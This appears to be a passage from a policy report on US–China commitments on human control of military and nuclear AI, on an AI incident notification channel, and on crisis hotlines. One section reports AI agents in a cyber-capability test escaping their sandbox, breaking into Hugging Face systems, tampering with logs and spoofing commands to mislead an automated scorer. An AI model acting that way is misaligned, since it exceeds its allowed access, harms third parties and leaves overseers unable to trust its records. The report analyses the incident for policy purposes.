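In Lima the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than undertaking to guarantee it. The word "maintain" implies that people already had control, so neither military had to change anything. The statement does not define human control. It leaves open which person must decide, how much time that person needs and what information they must have. It also applies to a single step in a longer process:

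| Step in a nuclear crisis | 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France | Lima statement by the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a possible attack | Human control and involvement, if the step is "critical" | No requirement |
| Preparing targets and response options | Human control and involvement, if "critical" | No requirement |
| Advising the leader | Human control and involvement, if "critical" | No requirement |
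| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | Human control |
| Transmitting and carrying out the order | Human control and involvement, if "critical" | Unclear |

Biden and Xi's Lima statement does not mention detecting an attack or passing on messages, which are also part of nuclear command and control. It is therefore compatible with the support work that AI is thought to do already in nuclear forces. News reports often describe the statement as much broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times, for example, wrote in May 2026 that the two sides had agreed to keep AI "out of the command and control of nuclear weapons".

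In a crisis, an official who believed the broader version might discover AI in China's early-warning network and accuse Beijing of breaking a promise it never made. The broader version also makes the nuclear danger look better managed than it is. Suppose a warning system that uses AI predicts that 30 missiles will land in 12 minutes, and a second program ranks four responses, with a nuclear strike first. The president thinks for five minutes, orders the strike, and only afterwards learns that there were no missiles. A person made the decision, so the government could claim that it had respected the Lima statement. The models tested by Jensen and colleagues were so inconsistent that the program might have given different advice had an aide asked again.

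The wording is also unclear about decisions that a leader makes in advance. A government could build a system that launches missiles automatically when sensors detect nuclear explosions and the leadership stops responding. A leader would have chosen to switch it on, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody would judge at the moment of launch whether the sensors were right. The two governments could disagree about whether this counts as human control or violates the commitment.

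### Two accounts of Shenzhen

If Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 would go well beyond nuclear weapons. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, he told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

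These sentences describe different rules. The first covers every military decision, even the route of a supply truck, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. The last applies to the launch of an operation, so it could leave every later decision to software. "Involved" is weaker than "human control" in the Lima statement, and Bessent speaks of decisions that the AI makes. A diplomat would have to choose one version before anyone could follow it.

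The Chinese account is more general than Bessent's. Rediff (2026) reports his claim alongside Xinhua's English wording, in which Xi says the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" but does not mention the military. Yang and Wang's account places the sentence about AI among Xi's own remarks. A separate paragraph covers what the two sides agreed, and it mentions only an action plan for a "constructive strategic stability" relationship. Here "strategic stability" describes the relationship as a whole, much as Chinese participants used it in the earlier nuclear dialogue, so the plan may have little to do with weapons.

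The sentence was not new either. Xi had said in talks with Trump at the White House on 24 September that people should keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua. If he only repeated this in Shenzhen, Bessent may have given a general remark a military meaning. But China's armed forces had publicly taken a position close to Bessent's version. A few hours before the White House talks, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people should lead military uses of AI and that weapons systems should always remain under human control, Sina Finance reported. Jiang was answering a question about the American military's reported use of AI in its operations. He was stating China's view of how all countries should behave, and possibly criticising the United States, rather than announcing an agreement with it.

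VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Trump, Xi and Putin adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Realitatea lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United Nations. Trump's own remarks do not spell out the understanding either. He told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, and told NBC that they had not gone into definitions. Frudd's newspaper, the Epoch Times, asked the White House for more detail but had received no reply by publication.

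There are reasons to believe Bessent. He was in the American delegation, and China's public position makes it plausible that Xi would have agreed. Sputnik's report of Bessent's speech on 11 November includes keeping human judgement in command, so the idea was on the American agenda beforehand. But he was presenting the agreement as a major achievement of his president's trip. A report of the same speech by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视), *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), mentions a channel for warnings and an exchange of testing standards, but nothing about military decisions. The two outlets may have reported different parts of the speech.

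The people who would have to apply such a rule seem to have had little part in making it. UDN names no defence official in either delegation, and China's defence ministry says its minister, Dong Jun, was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November (国防部, 2026). Trump and Xi both have the authority to order their armed forces to comply, but a television interview is not such an order, and neither president has announced one.

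So far, the United States says the leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and China has published a compatible but much vaguer sentence. If an American diplomat later accused China of breaking the understanding, there would be no Chinese statement from Shenzhen on military decisions to quote. China could reply that it had promised only to keep AI in general under human control, and the next American administration could say it had inherited no written commitment. The two governments could fix this by adding one sentence to the planned action plan or another joint text, but they would first have to agree on what it meant.

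### A commander with 20 seconds

Suppose states A and B are fighting a conventional war, and a colonel in state A commands the missiles that protect an airbase. Her decision-support system reports that twelve of state B's mobile launchers are preparing to fire on the base, and recommends destroying all of them. To hit the launchers before they move, her missiles must leave within 40 seconds. Loading the targets takes 20 seconds, so she has 20 seconds to approve or reject the recommendation.

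The screen shows twelve locations, each with a confidence score of 93 per cent. She approves after 15 seconds, just over one second per location, which is too little time to look at the images. Even if the scores are accurate and the errors independent, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one location does not contain a launcher.

The colonel was involved under Bessent's wording, since the missiles would not have launched without her. But his wording would also allow looser arrangements. A general could approve an operation in the morning and let the system choose targets for the rest of the day. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American administration has not explained whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm every strike. A system could also fire unless the colonel cancelled within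 20 seconds. It would then attack if she froze or lost her connection, although its designers could still say that it gave a person the final decision.

The American glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue sets a higher standard by requiring the operator's decision to be informed as well as conscious. The colonel's decision was conscious, but she had only a score to base it on. To meet the standard, the system would have to show her the evidence and wait for her approval before firing, and she would need enough time to examine the evidence and the authority to refuse.

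Time is the hardest of these to guarantee. A rule that gave the colonel five minutes would let the launchers fire, and few armed forces would accept that. Some warships already carry guns that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly, so militaries would ask for an exception for defence. That exception would be hard to limit, since the colonel struck state B's territory to defend an airbase.

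"Major" also needs a definition, and one based on the target would be more useful for preventing escalation than one based on the number of weapons. Twelve missiles are a small part of a war, but if some of the launchers they target can carry nuclear warheads, state B may believe that state A has begun to destroy its nuclear forces. In the invented crisis at sea, the captain shot down only one aircraft, and ten minutes later both sides were close to war. Under a target-based definition, the two governments could, for example, call any attack on the other's territory, nuclear-capable forces or warning systems major, whatever its size, and require a senior commander to approve it.

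Software could also defeat this rule. A system that handles minor actions alone and refers major ones to a person must first recognise which are major. A program that mistakes a nuclear-capable launcher for an ordinary truck would destroy it without human approval. Requiring approval for every strike of a certain kind, even when the target looks unimportant, is safer but slows the force down.

Both militaries value speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. He also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through cases like the colonel's would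 show negotiators where their definitions fail.

### Was the commitment cheap?

Sceptics can argue that Biden and Xi gave up nothing in the Lima statement because neither country wanted automated launch. Human control over nuclear use was already American policy. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first and keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it has had little need to launch within minutes. Its leaders also have a political reason to avoid automation, which would reduce the Communist Party's control over the country's most powerful weapons.

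This is mostly right about the weapons, but it doesn't explain why China had refused. If the sentence had no political downside, Beijing could have accepted similar language earlier in 2024. By agreeing at Lima, Xi let the two presidents take up nuclear weapons and AI while official arms control talks were stopped. Renshaw and Hunnicutt call the agreement a first-of-its-kind step on two issues where progress had been elusive. Sullivan made the same point when he spoke of breaking the seal.

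A promise that is easy to keep today may also become harder to keep. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to consider automatic retaliation, and faster missiles could strengthen that reason. After Lima, a general who proposed such a system would be asking the president to abandon a position that two presidents had stated publicly. Officials and other governments that opposed the idea could cite the statement. This influence is modest and hard to observe, because its main effect would be to discourage people from proposing such systems.

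The record since 2024 only partly supports the idea that the agreement set a precedent. Experts in the unofficial talks, including Colin Kahl, have built on it in their discussions and proposals. If Bessent's account is accurate, the principle would extend to conventional war, under a president who had let his predecessor's AI dialogue lapse. But in the two years after the Lima sentence, officials added nothing to it in writing.

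The Shenzhen understanding can also be criticised because the governments have not defined the commitment, so it does not yet restrict either of them. A serious limit on AI in major military actions would restrict systems in which both countries are investing. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities, according to Frudd. An American law could give the commitment some substance on one side. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them.

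The Lima commitment is therefore the stronger of the two, even though it covers much less. Both leaders are known to have accepted its published wording, and each government benefits from keeping it whatever the other does. The commitment Bessent describes would do more to prevent a crisis like the one at sea, which involved no nuclear decision until the end. But commanders would have to accept delays that could lose them a battle, and they would want to know that the other side was accepting them too.

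### Why nobody can check compliance

At present, the governments could not know whether the commitment was being kept. Centrum.cz reports that they have published neither rules for the Shenzhen understanding nor a way to check compliance, and the White House's text of the Lima statement does not provide for inspections either. Without a definition of human control, an inspector would not know what to look for. Even with one, checking compliance would be harder than inspecting software usually is, because the inspector would have to establish what a person understood and was free to do.

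An outside observer cannot tell from a missile launch whether a president or a program ordered it. A log could show that a colonel pressed "approve", but her government would hold the log and could alter it. Even an unaltered log would not show whether she had understood the recommendation or could have refused it without ending her career.

Inspectors could learn more by watching a drill, where they could measure how long officers take to respond and see whether the system holds fire when nobody answers. But a military might behave better than usual while inspectors watched, and could change a setting from "wait for approval" to "fire unless cancelled" after they left. It would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when inspectors would probably have gone home. For nuclear forces, even a drill could reveal who may authorise a launch and how the order travels, which would help an enemy prevent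 a launch.

A weapon's behaviour can sometimes expose a violation in conventional war. If 200 drones choose and hit 200 separate targets within two seconds of finding them, nobody can have examined each strike. But the drones' owner could reply that a commander had approved the operation as a whole, which would satisfy the loosest reading of "involved". Intelligence agencies might also intercept an order or recruit an engineer who knew how the system worked. A government that learned of a violation this way could seldom prove it in public without exposing the source.

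Outsiders' best evidence about nuclear launch comes from hardware. Software cannot fire a warhead stored many kilometres from its missile, and moving warheads to missiles takes people, vehicles and time. China stores most of its warheads, which is a better assurance against automated launch than the Lima sentence, although outsiders can only estimate how many are in storage. This assurance may not last. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that in 2024 the Pentagon expected China to hold many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. The United States offers less assurance of this kind because it already keeps hundreds of warheads on missiles that are ready to launch.

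## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China each gave the incident channel one sentence in their accounts of the September 2026 summit, which are reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Neither government named the office that would send or receive messages through the channel, or set a starting date. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz adds that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would handle communications on each side.

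In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of warnings about "serious" incidents and said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). "Serious" implies a threshold, but he did not give one. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he also did not say whether the channel was working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days after the speech, and neither government has since announced a host office, a definition or an opening date.

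### What a working channel needs

The most detailed public design is Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposes a voluntary line between the two countries for sharing technical facts, without imposing obligations. The paper previews research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson and Koh wrote it after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, before the governments had agreed on a channel, and call their recommendations provisional. Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, propose a larger standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards.

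Somebody has to detect the incident. The company that runs an AI agent usually has the best record of what the agent did, while the owner of a network the agent breaks into sees only the agent's traffic. If a criminal runs a freely downloadable model on private computers, no company has such a record, and both governments may learn of the incident only from the damage.

The US and China can warn each other only about AI incidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that Trump's AI task force met in November to discuss national standards for such reports, but the administration has not announced a mandatory rule. A 2015 law that protects American companies when they voluntarily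 share information on cyber threats was due to lapse in early December. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Karson and Koh consider reporting systems underdeveloped in both countries. They would start work on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

**A threshold for notice.** Officials need to know which incidents to report. Triolo and Kyle Chan, of Brookings, told VOA what they expected the governments to choose, while Karson and Koh recommend a definition of their own. The three versions would treat the same intrusion differently:

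| Source | What would trigger a notice | Agents enter a power company's network but have damaged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Notice |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Probably no notice |
| Karson and Koh | An AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response | Depends on how officials judge the danger |

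Triolo's trigger gives the earliest warning but, like a rule covering every AI-enabled exercise, could produce too many notices. Chan's avoids this by applying only after harm occurs, but by then the other government may already have blamed its rival. A threshold based on the target could help. Tsinghua CISS suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. They could then report any unauthorised entry by AI agents into protected systems, such as a power grid or a hospital, regardless of the damage.

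The person who receives a notice has to understand it. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institute or in a new regulator. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which has experience running the American end of a nuclear notification centre, lead for the United States. It would have support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models before release under agreements with their developers. The Foreign Ministry could lead for China with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The US Treasury and the Chinese vice premier for trade, who lead the actual dialogue, have no role in this plan.

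Karson and Koh want a standard message template that borrows from existing AI incident databases and the OECD's reporting framework. The template should probably have fields for the time of the incident, the networks affected, the internet addresses involved, whether the agents are still running, how to stop them, and what the sender does not yet know. The US and China would have to agree on translations beforehand, since even the word "system" confused the experts in the Thailand talks.

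A government that receives a notice about an AI incident has to establish that it came from the other government and that it is accurate. Codes can confirm who sent it. Technical staff would check its accuracy by comparing it with their own network records.

Karson and Koh want notices to reach technical staff without first going through political officials. News of an intrusion into nuclear command networks would also have to reach both presidents quickly, as Sisson recommends. One duty office could deliver both kinds of message if it had standing instructions about whom to wake and military commanders knew to expect its call.

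### AI agents in a foreign power grid

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, as reported in AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, they found a way to communicate through an internal software service and then exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They collected exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into some of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, estimated that about 700 agents took part.

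Other companies could have the same problem. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

Neither break-in is known to have caused a dispute between Washington and Beijing. But Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warned that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The invented case below replaces Hugging Face with a Chinese electricity company and keeps the dates of the real intrusion and its detection. It assumes the channel is open.

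- 11 July. Agents from an American company's test enter the electricity company's network with leaked passwords.
- 12 July. Chinese engineers find the intruders and trace them to an American data centre. Beijing asks through the channel whether Washington knows anything. The American duty officer has received no report from any company and replies that the government knows of no such operation.
- 13 July. The agents stop. Chinese investigators see an intruder that studied the grid's controls and left, which is also how a military might prepare an attack.
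- 19 July. The American company discovers what its agents did. No federal rule makes it report the incident, and its lawyers want to know more before anyone calls the government.
- 21 July. The company informs CAISI. Officials spend a day arguing over whether the incident meets the threshold, because no lights went out.
- 22 July. Washington sends a notice, 11 days after the break-in. In Beijing, it appears to contradict the reply of 12 July.

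The longest delay is in detection, which a question from Beijing might shorten but faster diplomacy would not. If CAISI had asked the leading AI companies on 12 July to search their records for the addresses in the Chinese message, one of them might have found the agents within hours. The duty officer could also have replied that the government was checking with companies, instead of appearing to deny the incident. A channel that governments can use for questions as well as warnings is therefore more useful than one they can use only after a company admits responsibility.

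Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the notice. Its engineers could check the addresses, times and stolen passwords in the notice against their own records, but a match would show only that the Americans knew about the operation. An intelligence agency that had planned the intrusion would know the same details, and could stop its agents on request as easily as a company could.

The company's records might be wrong too. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found that agents tried to tamper with logs and "spoofed" commands, appearing to run one instruction while running another. Spoofing appeared in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed and was aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. But an official who relied on such a log could still send Beijing false information in good faith.

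More convincing evidence would also reveal more. To prove that the agents escaped by accident, the company might have to disclose the flaw they exploited, the goal of the test and the model's capabilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, a former senior Pentagon aide who leads national security strategy work at OpenAI, advised Americans on 2 November to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared with China. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

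Karson and Koh would keep arguments about blame off the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by governments through other mechanisms. This would help technicians exchange facts without reopening every dispute about hacking. But a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion is itself a claim about blame, and it is what Beijing would most want to hear. Technicians could immediately send the network addresses and the means of stopping the agents, while a senior official separately gave the political assurance.

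American officials would have similar doubts if the agents came from a Chinese company. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that the two governments promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge that. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

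### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take hours to arrive. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in August 1963 to shorten that delay. It was a teleprinter link, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Written messages gave each side an exact text to translate and time to think about a reply. Operators sent regular test messages to make sure the equipment worked.

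American and Soviet leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean might otherwise have taken the flight for an intervention in the war. This is the closest historical parallel to a notice about an AI incident, because one government explained an alarming movement before the other could misread it. However, Soviet ships and radar could check Johnson's message by watching where the aircraft went, and the recipient of a notice about an AI incident would lack that advantage.

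The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set up regular consultations where American and Soviet naval officers could go through each other's complaints in private. Serious incidents became less common, although Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Both countries had large navies operating close to each other, so each could expect the agreement's rules to protect its own crews.

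In 1998 the United States and China set up maritime talks with regular meetings but no detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Karson and Koh write that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered both then and after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

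The maritime talks survived that crisis, but China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. They resumed in April 2024. The talks have been reliable enough for officers to review past incidents, but not for handling a crisis. Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on these talks, so it would need a separate emergency line.

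The two defence ministries have had such a line, the Defense Telephone Link, but Karson and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the shooting-down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

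### Why China has left calls unanswered

Silence can be a deliberate protest. Karson and Koh describe how China left the defence line unused in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure, which included cancelling military talks. Not using a line is one of the easiest ways for a government to show anger without using force.

Chinese officers probably also fail to answer because they lack the authority to speak before party leaders have settled on a position. An officer who does so risks saying something the leaders will later contradict. The leaders may themselves be waiting for facts from the armed forces, so the Americans get no answer during the hours when they most want one.

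China also objects to what the Americans want these lines for. Its officials have long argued that the United States could prevent dangerous encounters by keeping its ships and aircraft away from China's coast. From that point of view, a crisis line that China reliably answers makes American patrols safer and so encourages more of them.

This last objection applies less to an AI channel. American surveillance planes fly near China far more often than Chinese ones fly near the United States, but both countries have AI laboratories, and both have power grids and banks that AI agents could enter. Beijing might need to ask about an American agent as well as explain a Chinese one. Karson and Koh regard this rough equality of risk as the best protection against China demanding concessions in return for taking part. Chinese experts have also proposed communication on AI incidents and joint or parallel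 crisis exercises, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Karson and Koh also hope to avoid political interruptions by putting civilian agencies in charge. The record gives limited support for this. After Pelosi's visit, China suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military talks. Kimmel warns that a hotline could go unanswered in a politically sensitive AI incident, as the 2023 call did, and China-US Focus considers an AI hotline of "questionable value" given the history of earlier hotlines.

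Regular use might make the channel harder to abandon. Karson and Koh want routine exchanges between emergencies, so that the staff know one another and notice when the line fails. Software flaws could be a suitable subject for these exchanges. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 possible topics for the official dialogue. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the respondents have seen many such talks fail.

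Unlike a telephone call that nobody answers, a written notice can be useful even if nobody replies. Chinese engineers could use a list of addresses in the notice to block rogue agents while their leaders were still refusing to speak to Washington. A written channel would work best for an accident that both sides want to contain. If agents had shut down a hospital and patients had died, technicians might still read the notice, but Chinese leaders would face public anger and could decide that replying would look weak.

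### Whether it covers military AI

Neither government has said whether the channel covers military systems. The September texts refer to AI or SI incidents in general, so they do not exclude a faulty drone or a targeting error. Most of the other evidence suggests that the channel is for civilian accidents. Economic officials negotiated the channel, and the incidents that experts described to VOA mostly involve hacking and damage to infrastructure. Sisson divided them into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A software failure on a patrolling warship does not clearly fit either category.

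The two IAPS proposals differ on military involvement. Karson and Koh would keep the channel in civilian hands because political shocks easily interrupt military contacts. Godek and Elmgren want separate military and non-military groups in their dialogue, and would adapt the maritime talks and the defence telephone line to cover military AI in the physical world. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly recommends adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' existing crisis procedures and exercises.

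The planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces could connect to the incident channel, but nobody has announced that it will. The Chinese statement gave few details of the memorandum, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On the American side, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is vice chair of the task force discussing how companies should report incidents. His position could help a civilian report reach the military, but no published plan gives him a role in the channel.

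A civilian accident can also become a military problem. If AI agents that a company was testing entered a network that carried Chinese nuclear orders, the warning would have to get from the company's engineers to the officers deciding whether to move missiles. Those officers would need to know beforehand what the channel was and how much to trust it. A fault in a weapon would be harder to report, because the armed forces would hold the records and might refuse to show them to a civilian agency, let alone to a rival.

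Even a channel that covered military AI would be too slow for some accidents. In the hypothetical crisis at sea, the patrol aircraft was shot down four minutes after the collision. A notice sent from the destroyer through Washington and Beijing to the pilot would not have arrived in time. The destroyer's crew would have had to explain the collision by radio, on a frequency the aircraft was already monitoring.

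## Talks among other nuclear-armed states

While the United States and China were setting up their AI dialogue in 2026, the United States and Russia had no nuclear arms control talks. Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, and no agreement between the United States and China covers it. India and Pakistan have far smaller arsenals, but in May 2025 they fought each other for four days with missiles and drones.

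### The United States and Russia after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says it received no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. After the treaty expired in February 2026, American officials criticised it as a bad deal and called for a new one that includes China. Russia answered that wider talks should also include Britain and France.

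In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that, for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States had no formal arms control agreements, no informal limits and no negotiations. Russia has said it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper there was no information that the United States had exceeded them, though it was preparing to expand its forces. Each side has to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is staying within the limits, because inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

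Russian officials gave mixed signals about new talks. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow had noticed American hints about discussing strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. He added that no such dialogue was under way and that Washington would first have to change its policy towards Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. On 20 October he said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, RIA Novosti reported. The same day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for talks to start urgently and said the lack of a treaty was extremely dangerous. Peskov may have been describing what Russia wanted and Ryabkov what he expected, but their statements could have left American officials unsure of Russia's position.

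The last sustained official talks between the United States and Russia were the Strategic Stability Dialogue, which Presidents Biden and Putin launched in June 2021. That September the delegations set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title is broad enough to cover military AI, but the short joint statement announcing the groups did not mention it. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before the groups produced any agreement.

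The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and Western analysts generally believe that Russia has kept it. By most accounts, it is not fully automatic, because duty officers in a bunker still have to act before missiles can launch. Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France nor the Lima statement, and American negotiators have no official meeting at which to ask how much of Perimeter depends on people.

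Unofficial contacts between Americans and Russians have a longer history than those between Americans and Chinese. Pugwash continued after the Cold War and held a conference in Hiroshima in November 2025. Retired American and Russian generals and intelligence officers began meeting in 2010 as the Elbe Group, with support from Harvard University. Such people can still explain to each other how their militaries think, but their influence depends on whether officials are willing to listen. A Russian foreign ministry source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no reason for new initiatives under present conditions, so even a good proposal from such meetings would have had trouble reaching a negotiation in 2026.

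### Three leaders in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met for about an hour and a half in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, reprinted in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). The first three points cover United Nations reform, the supply of refined oil products, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

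Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in his 1984 State of the Union address, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it at Geneva in November 1985 (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but the leaders set no date for it. The declaration also contains no arms reductions, although denuclearisation was Trump's stated goal for the meeting (Lotz 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*).

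China had a reason to accept this wording, since a dialogue about risk need not limit anyone's weapons. It has consistently refused three-way negotiations on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller, and it wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. But it could agree to warn the others of missile tests, for example, without revealing how many missiles it has. Without such limits, the promise is less valuable to Washington, which wants to restrain China's build-up.

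According to Ozimek, the White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries published nearly identical versions of the promise of a nuclear dialogue, differing mainly in the order of the names. This is an improvement on the US–China summit in September, after which the two governments issued separate accounts and used different terms for AI. Diplomats can now quote the same sentence to all three countries when holding any of them to the promise.

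The declaration does not mention AI. Putin told reporters afterwards that the leaders had talked about the threats AI could create, and that "in general everyone agreed" to pay attention to some of its uses so that they would not endanger security. The Russian news agency Prime reported in its headline that the leaders had agreed on the safe use of AI, a much stronger claim than Putin made. He did not say which uses he meant, mention nuclear command or describe any follow-up. His remark is evidence that the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers talked about AI, but it does not add a commitment to the declaration.

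#### Xi's proposal for a crisis mechanism

Xi told Trump and Putin that "minor frictions could escalate into major conflicts" if major powers did not communicate. TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges* reports that he proposed regular high-level exchanges, open channels at all levels, and "mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention". Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* also describes this as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement among the three, and the declaration does not include it.

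Putin called the meeting serious joint work but said that the leaders had not agreed to hold such meetings regularly, according to the Russian magazine Expert. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more optimistic and said that the three countries would maintain coordination at the working level. Both statements can be true, since officials can meet without their presidents. Nobody has said which officials would meet, or whether they would be military officers.

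A three-way mechanism could prevent some mistakes that a two-way line would not. If the United States fired a land-based missile at North Korea, for example, it would fly over Russia. Russian officers would have minutes to work out where it was heading, perhaps with the help of software trained on few real launches, and Chinese officers would see a missile coming towards their border. A single message to both capitals would be faster than two calls in different languages, and each government would know what the other had been told.

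For many accidents, though, a third party would be a hindrance. A navy whose uncrewed vessel had rammed a Chinese boat might admit the fault to Beijing but be more reluctant to describe it to Moscow. China and Russia are also close partners, so American officials could fear that anything they disclosed would help both. China's proposal also fits poorly with its record of not answering American crisis calls. Xi may have wanted a mechanism because it would treat China as an equal of the two older nuclear powers. The mechanism could still be useful in that case, and the motive might give Chinese officers a reason to answer.

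Kimball welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He thought the summit could at best start a process leading to sustained talks, The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports. Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to carry it out.

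### The five recognised nuclear-weapon states

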